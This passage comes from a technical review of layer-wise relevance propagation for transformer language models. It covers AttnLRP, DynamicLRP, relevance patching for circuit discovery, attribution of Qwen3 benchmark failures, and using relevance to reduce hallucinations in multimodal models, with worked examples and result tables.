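Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. This makes attention an ordinary linear layer with weights p_i, to which the basic rule applies. In the example, the two values receive relevance of 2.4 and 0.4, and the match scores receive none. With a constant standard deviation, the inputs 1, 2 and 6 receive −0.15, −0.31 and 1.85, which add up to the required 1.39. Programmers only have to set the software not to calculate derivatives for these factors, then run gradient times input as usual.

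Ali and colleagues tested the two changes on nine datasets of texts, images and molecules. In one test, they replaced every word of a text with a placeholder, then restored the words in order of relevance while recording the probability of the correct class. A better ranking raises this probability sooner, which gives a higher average probability.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | Hate speech in tweets |
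|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Constant normalisation only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Using the attention and normalisation changes together gave the best result on all nine datasets. Most of the gain came from the normalisation change, and on IMDB the attention change alone made results slightly worse.

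The attention rule can show which information attention moved, but not why the model attended to a particular token, because queries and keys get no relevance through it. For example, a misleading word in the question might make a model attend to the wrong paragraph. If the word affected the output only through the match scores between queries and keys, the heatmap may leave it blank.

Ali and colleagues used their method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Common Western male names such as "Lee" and "Barry" pushed the result most strongly towards positive, while "Saddam Hussein" and "Castro" pushed it towards negative. Ali and colleagues avoided testing the model on altered sentences because these might be unlike its training data. But without swapping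 the names, one cannot tell whether changing only the name in a review would change how the classifier treats it.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers had no rule for the activation functions in the MLPs. Most transformers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, and the usual solution is to pass relevance through them unchanged.

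### AttnLRP: sharing relevance between the factors

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed rules that let relevance reach the queries and keys as well. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, restate the two main ones. The first divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. For the attention output y = Σ_i p_i v_i, each weight and each value receives

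R(p_i) = R(v_i) = (p_i v_i / 2y) · R(y),

apart from a small ε in the denominator. In the example, the first token contributes 2.4 to the output, so its attention weight and its value receive 1.2 each. The second token contributes 0.4, so its weight and value receive 0.2 each. The total is still 2.8.

The second rule takes the weights' relevance back through softmax to the match scores:

R(q_i) = q_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_j R(p_j)).

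The attention weights have a total relevance of 1.4. The first match score receives 1.386 × (1.2 − 0.8 × 1.4) = 0.11, and the second receives 0 because the score itself is 0.

| Treatment | Values | Match scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.4 and 0.4 | 0.22 and 0 | 3.02 |
| Constant attention weights | 2.4 and 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 2.8 |
| AttnLRP | 1.2 and 0.2 | 0.11 and 0 | 1.51 |

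AttnLRP therefore gives up strict conservation at the softmax step, where 1.29 of the 2.8 points reach no input. The rule comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates softmax by a weighted sum plus a constant. The constant is large because softmax would give each of the two tokens a weight of 0.5 even if every match score were zero. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, justify leaving out the constant's share because it contains no information about a particular input. That is sensible, but they also say that conservation still holds, which the example contradicts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, correctly describe AttnLRP as relaxing conservation to improve faithfulness.

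The softmax rule's results also depend on which value counts as zero, as the basic rule's do for pixels. Adding 1 to both match scores does not affect the attention weights, but it changes the scores' relevances from 0.11 and 0 to 0.19 and −0.08.

The equal split has a similar weakness when three quantities are multiplied. If a program calculates (a · b) · c, c receives half the relevance and a and b receive a quarter each. If it calculates a · (b · c), a receives half. Both programs always give the same output, so the difference in relevance comes only from how the code groups the multiplications.

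AttnLRP passes relevance through layer normalisation unchanged, as Bach and colleagues did with normalisation layers in 2015. For example, if the inputs are 1, 2 and 6 and the third output, 1.39, is being explained, the inputs receive relevances of 0, 0 and 1.39. This conserves the total relevance but leaves out the effect that the first two inputs have on the third output through the mean.

All these rules keep the signs of contributions, so the proof that the z-plus rule becomes class-insensitive does not cover them, but this does not guarantee that they are faithful. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how LRP scores can still differ from the effect of removing one input at a time.

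### Relevance for word order

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer without position information would treat "the car hit the van" and "the van hit the car" as the same collection of words. Transformers therefore also receive each token's position, a signal called positional encoding. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this signal contributes to the output and should get a share of the relevance.

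In the simplest design, the model adds a list of numbers for the position to the list for the token, entry by entry. Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance of each sum between the token and the position in proportion to their contributions, as the epsilon rule would. If the token contributes 0.6 to a sum and the position 0.2, a relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 for the token and 0.5 for the position. Earlier methods kept only the token's part, so their heatmaps did not conserve the total relevance.

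Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the match score reflects the distance between two tokens. Position has an effect only through these scores, so a method that treats attention weights as constants cannot assign it any relevance. Bakish and colleagues therefore build on AttnLRP. They give the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key, and collect the results separately for each layer.

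They report that their method clearly outperforms AttnLRP on both text and images, and that in some cases the relevance of positions alone does better than existing methods. But each token's final score adds up only the positive parts of its relevance, so the heatmap cannot show evidence against an answer and does not conserve relevance, even though the rules do.

### Rules for single operations

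Each new architecture still needed its own adaptation of LRP. Lee and Millan Arias note that the software for AttnLRP supports a fixed list of models and requires a modified copy of each. Attaoui and colleagues had warned of the same problem with HUDD. Lee and Millan Arias's alternative, DynamicLRP, has rules for basic operations such as addition and multiplication instead of whole layers. Deep learning libraries already record these operations in a computation graph to calculate derivatives, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards.

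The library stores only the values required to compute derivatives. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so a and b are not stored, but LRP requires them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP handles this with a placeholder called a promise. It postpones the division, continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recalculate a and b, and then completes the postponed steps.

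With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 99.92 per cent of 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including speech and image models. This shows that the method runs on many networks, but not that its explanations of them are right. The rule that Lee and Millan Arias give for addition divides relevance by absolute size:

R(a) = R(c) · |a| / (|a| + |b|).

Bach and colleagues showed in 2015 that this division can make evidence against a result look like evidence for it. Transformers add to the residual stream in every block, so an engineer who needs to see evidence against an answer should check how the software handles additions.

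### Finding the components behind a behaviour

A heatmap of the input shows which words mattered, but safety researchers may also need to know which part of the model was responsible. They can test this with activation patching. Suppose the prompt is "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", and the model correctly continues with "Anna". The researcher runs the model again with the names swapped, copies one component's activations from the second run into the first, and measures how the scores for the two names change. A large change means the component matters for this task. This method is too slow for large models because every component requires a separate run.

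Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, by multiplying the difference in each component's activations by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

estimated effect = (a_patch − a_original) · ρ.

LRP multiplies an activation by a number ρ to obtain its relevance. Relevance patching (RelP) needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

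Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with the results of activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. This is a stronger test than most in LRP's history because it compares relevance with effects measured inside the network. The table gives the correlations, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
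| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP was better in almost every case, and the improvement for MLP outputs was often very large. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so the improvement came from treating normalisation factors and parts of the activation functions as constants. This agrees with Ali and colleagues' finding that normalisation caused most of the trouble.

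The results are much weaker for the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where even the best correlation of 0.62 means that RelP's estimates account for less than 40 per cent of the variation in the measured effects. The correlation for the residual stream also fell with model size in all three families where the researchers tested more than one model. Qwen2-7B is small by the standards of 2026, so RelP may be better suited to choosing components for a real patching experiment than to replacing the experiment.

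Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They looked for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M, using features from sparse autoencoders as the components. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that translate activations into a larger set of more interpretable signals. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate. Both tasks involve predicting a single word, with a second prompt available for comparison. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave longer answers, and failures without an obvious second prompt, to future work.

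### Language model failures on ordinary benchmarks

In April 2026, Tan and colleagues published a study that tested AttnLRP on 926 naturally occurring errors by small Qwen3 models. The errors came from four benchmarks covering instruction following (IFEval), agent tasks (GAIA2), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus). The prompts for the agent tasks averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

They explain why a model preferred a wrong token to a better one. The starting relevance is the difference between the two logits:

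Δ = logit(wrong token) − logit(better token).

Words with positive relevance favoured the error, and those with negative relevance favoured the alternative. Fahmy and colleagues had decided against such contrastive explanations in HUDD.

This method requires finding the first token at which the answer goes wrong. Four other language models proposed candidates, and people checked those that at least two of the models agreed on. Replacing the wrong token with an alternative also had to put the model back on a correct path. Only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures on each benchmark passed all the checks. On IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers excluded about two thirds of the failures because they could find no suitable alternative token. The method thus applies to mistakes that depend on one token, which most of the failures did not.

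The number of cases that remained is not entirely clear. The percentages imply about 196, including 55 for IFEval, but an appendix refers to "all 21 clean IFEval cases".

Tan and colleagues found a plausible reason in the heatmap for most of the remaining failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. One prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction had negative relevance in the larger Qwen3-4B, meaning that it counted against writing the comma, but not in Qwen3-0.6B. Giving too little weight to a relevant word was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

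Heatmaps alone did not fully explain some failures. In one case, the prompt asked the model to repeat a request and then answer it. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" where the answer should have begun with a pair of angle brackets. The heatmap showed strong evidence for both outputs, so Tan and colleagues built an attribution graph, which traces relevance from token to token through the layers. The evidence for the brackets was stronger in the middle layers, but "First" gained more in the last layers.

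The graphs left a substantial share of the mathematics failures unexplained. For example, after "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4", the model continued with 0 instead of 1. No word in the prompt was misleading, and the error lay in the calculation. The graphs give only one relevance score per token and layer, and Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors requires analyzing individual neurons.

These verdicts depend on human judgement. Two people who had not yet discussed their definitions agreed on whether attribution explained a failure in 47 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and on the type of failure in 39 to 58 per cent. After the discussion, agreement rose to 88 and 83 per cent respectively on EvalPlus, the only benchmark where it was measured again. To decide that a model gave a word too little weight, a person needs an opinion about how much weight it deserved. A heatmap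 that merely fails to match that opinion can easily seem to explain an error.

Tan and colleagues obtained firmer evidence from an experiment on 60 of the failures, in which they masked the most relevant words one by one until the model no longer ranked the wrong token above the correct one.

| Method | Average number of words masked | Failures in which the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
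| Ali and colleagues' rules | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Both versions of LRP found influential words faster than the gradient did, and the two versions differed little from each other. However, a changed prediction may still be wrong, and the comparison did not include masking words at random.

Tan and colleagues also followed the same failures in larger models and through the training of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. As the models improved, relevance shifted towards the better token, which they interpret as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But relevance is a division of the logit difference, so it will tend to shift towards the better token when the difference does. The more informative result is that the words of the instruction counted against the error in the larger models but not at all in the smallest one.

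### Using relevance to reduce hallucinations

In May 2026, Allouche and Keshet used AttnLRP to change a model's answers rather than explain them. They studied models that answer questions about images or sounds and sometimes hallucinate, describing things that are not there. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image received only about 10 per cent of the relevance and the text the rest, which suggested that the model relied too little on the image.

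Their method, LIME (unrelated to an older explanation method with the same name), makes small temporary changes to the keys and values before the model produces each token. An optimisation algorithm chooses the changes by minimising

L = L_rel + λ · L_KL.

The first term falls as more relevance moves to the image or sound. The second term penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and discards the changes it does make once each token is generated.

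On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, LIME raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent, compared with 87.0 per cent for the best competing method. When the model described pictures freely, the share of sentences that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent. The descriptions mentioned 72 per cent of the objects actually present, down from 75.2 per cent.

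The share of relevance on the image rose from 10 to 17 per cent, but this only confirms that the algorithm worked as designed. Allouche and Keshet tested whether relevance was responsible for the better answers by varying which tokens gained or lost it and keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| More for randomly chosen tokens | 83.4% |
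| More for the whole image | 90.4% |
| More for the object in question | 92.1% |
| Less for the whole image | 82.7% |
| Less for the object in question | 79.8% |

This is the expected order if relevance showed what the model relied on, and the random condition rules out the possibility that any disturbance helps. But Allouche and Keshet say the correct answer to these questions is always "yes", so a change that only made the model answer "yes" more often would produce the same gains. Their F1 scores, which combine missed objects with false alarms, cast doubt on that description. If every correct answer were "yes", there could be no false alarms, and an accuracy of 83.2 per cent would give an F1 score of 90.8, not the reported 83.1. The main test did include questions whose correct answer was "no", so a bias towards "yes" cannot explain the overall improvement.

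The method also slows text generation. With seven optimisation steps per token, LLaVA took 9.4 times as long as normal. On one set of questions, the method raised accuracy from 83.5 to 90.3 per cent, while MemVR, a rival that doesn't use LRP, reached 88.5 per cent with almost no delay. The extra accuracy may not justify the delay in a system that has to respond quickly.

### Clustering a transformer's failures

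The nearest counterpart to HUDD in this work is a small experiment in Tan and colleagues' appendix. They took 23 failures that the ordinary heatmaps had not explained and described each by the relevance of the last token at 29 points, from the input to the final layer of Qwen3-0.6B. They then used k-means to divide the failures into groups of 13, 7 and 3. Relevance built up gradually in the largest group, rose early in the second and rose late in the smallest.

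The groups did not correspond to recognisable kinds of failure. Tan and colleagues also grouped the failures by where the relevance came from, such as the other words in the text or the marker at its beginning. The two groupings agreed no better than chance (an index of −0.004, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Tan and colleagues concluded that no single way of clustering captured the variety of the failures.

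This is weak evidence against using HUDD's approach on transformers. The sample was tiny, nobody had planted known causes of failure, and the description reduced each layer to one number. HUDD compares the relevance of every neuron in a layer, so it can distinguish two failures with the same total relevance.

That comparison is harder to make for text than for cropped pictures of eyes. Two prompts usually differ in length, and words at the same position have nothing in common, so their internal heatmaps do not line up. One solution would be to compare only the last token's relevance, neuron by neuron, since that list of values has the same length for every prompt. Image transformers divide every picture into the same grid, so HUDD's distance formula could be applied to them directly. This might still not succeed, since PCX failed to isolate the planted timestamp when Pahde and colleagues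 applied it to a vision transformer.
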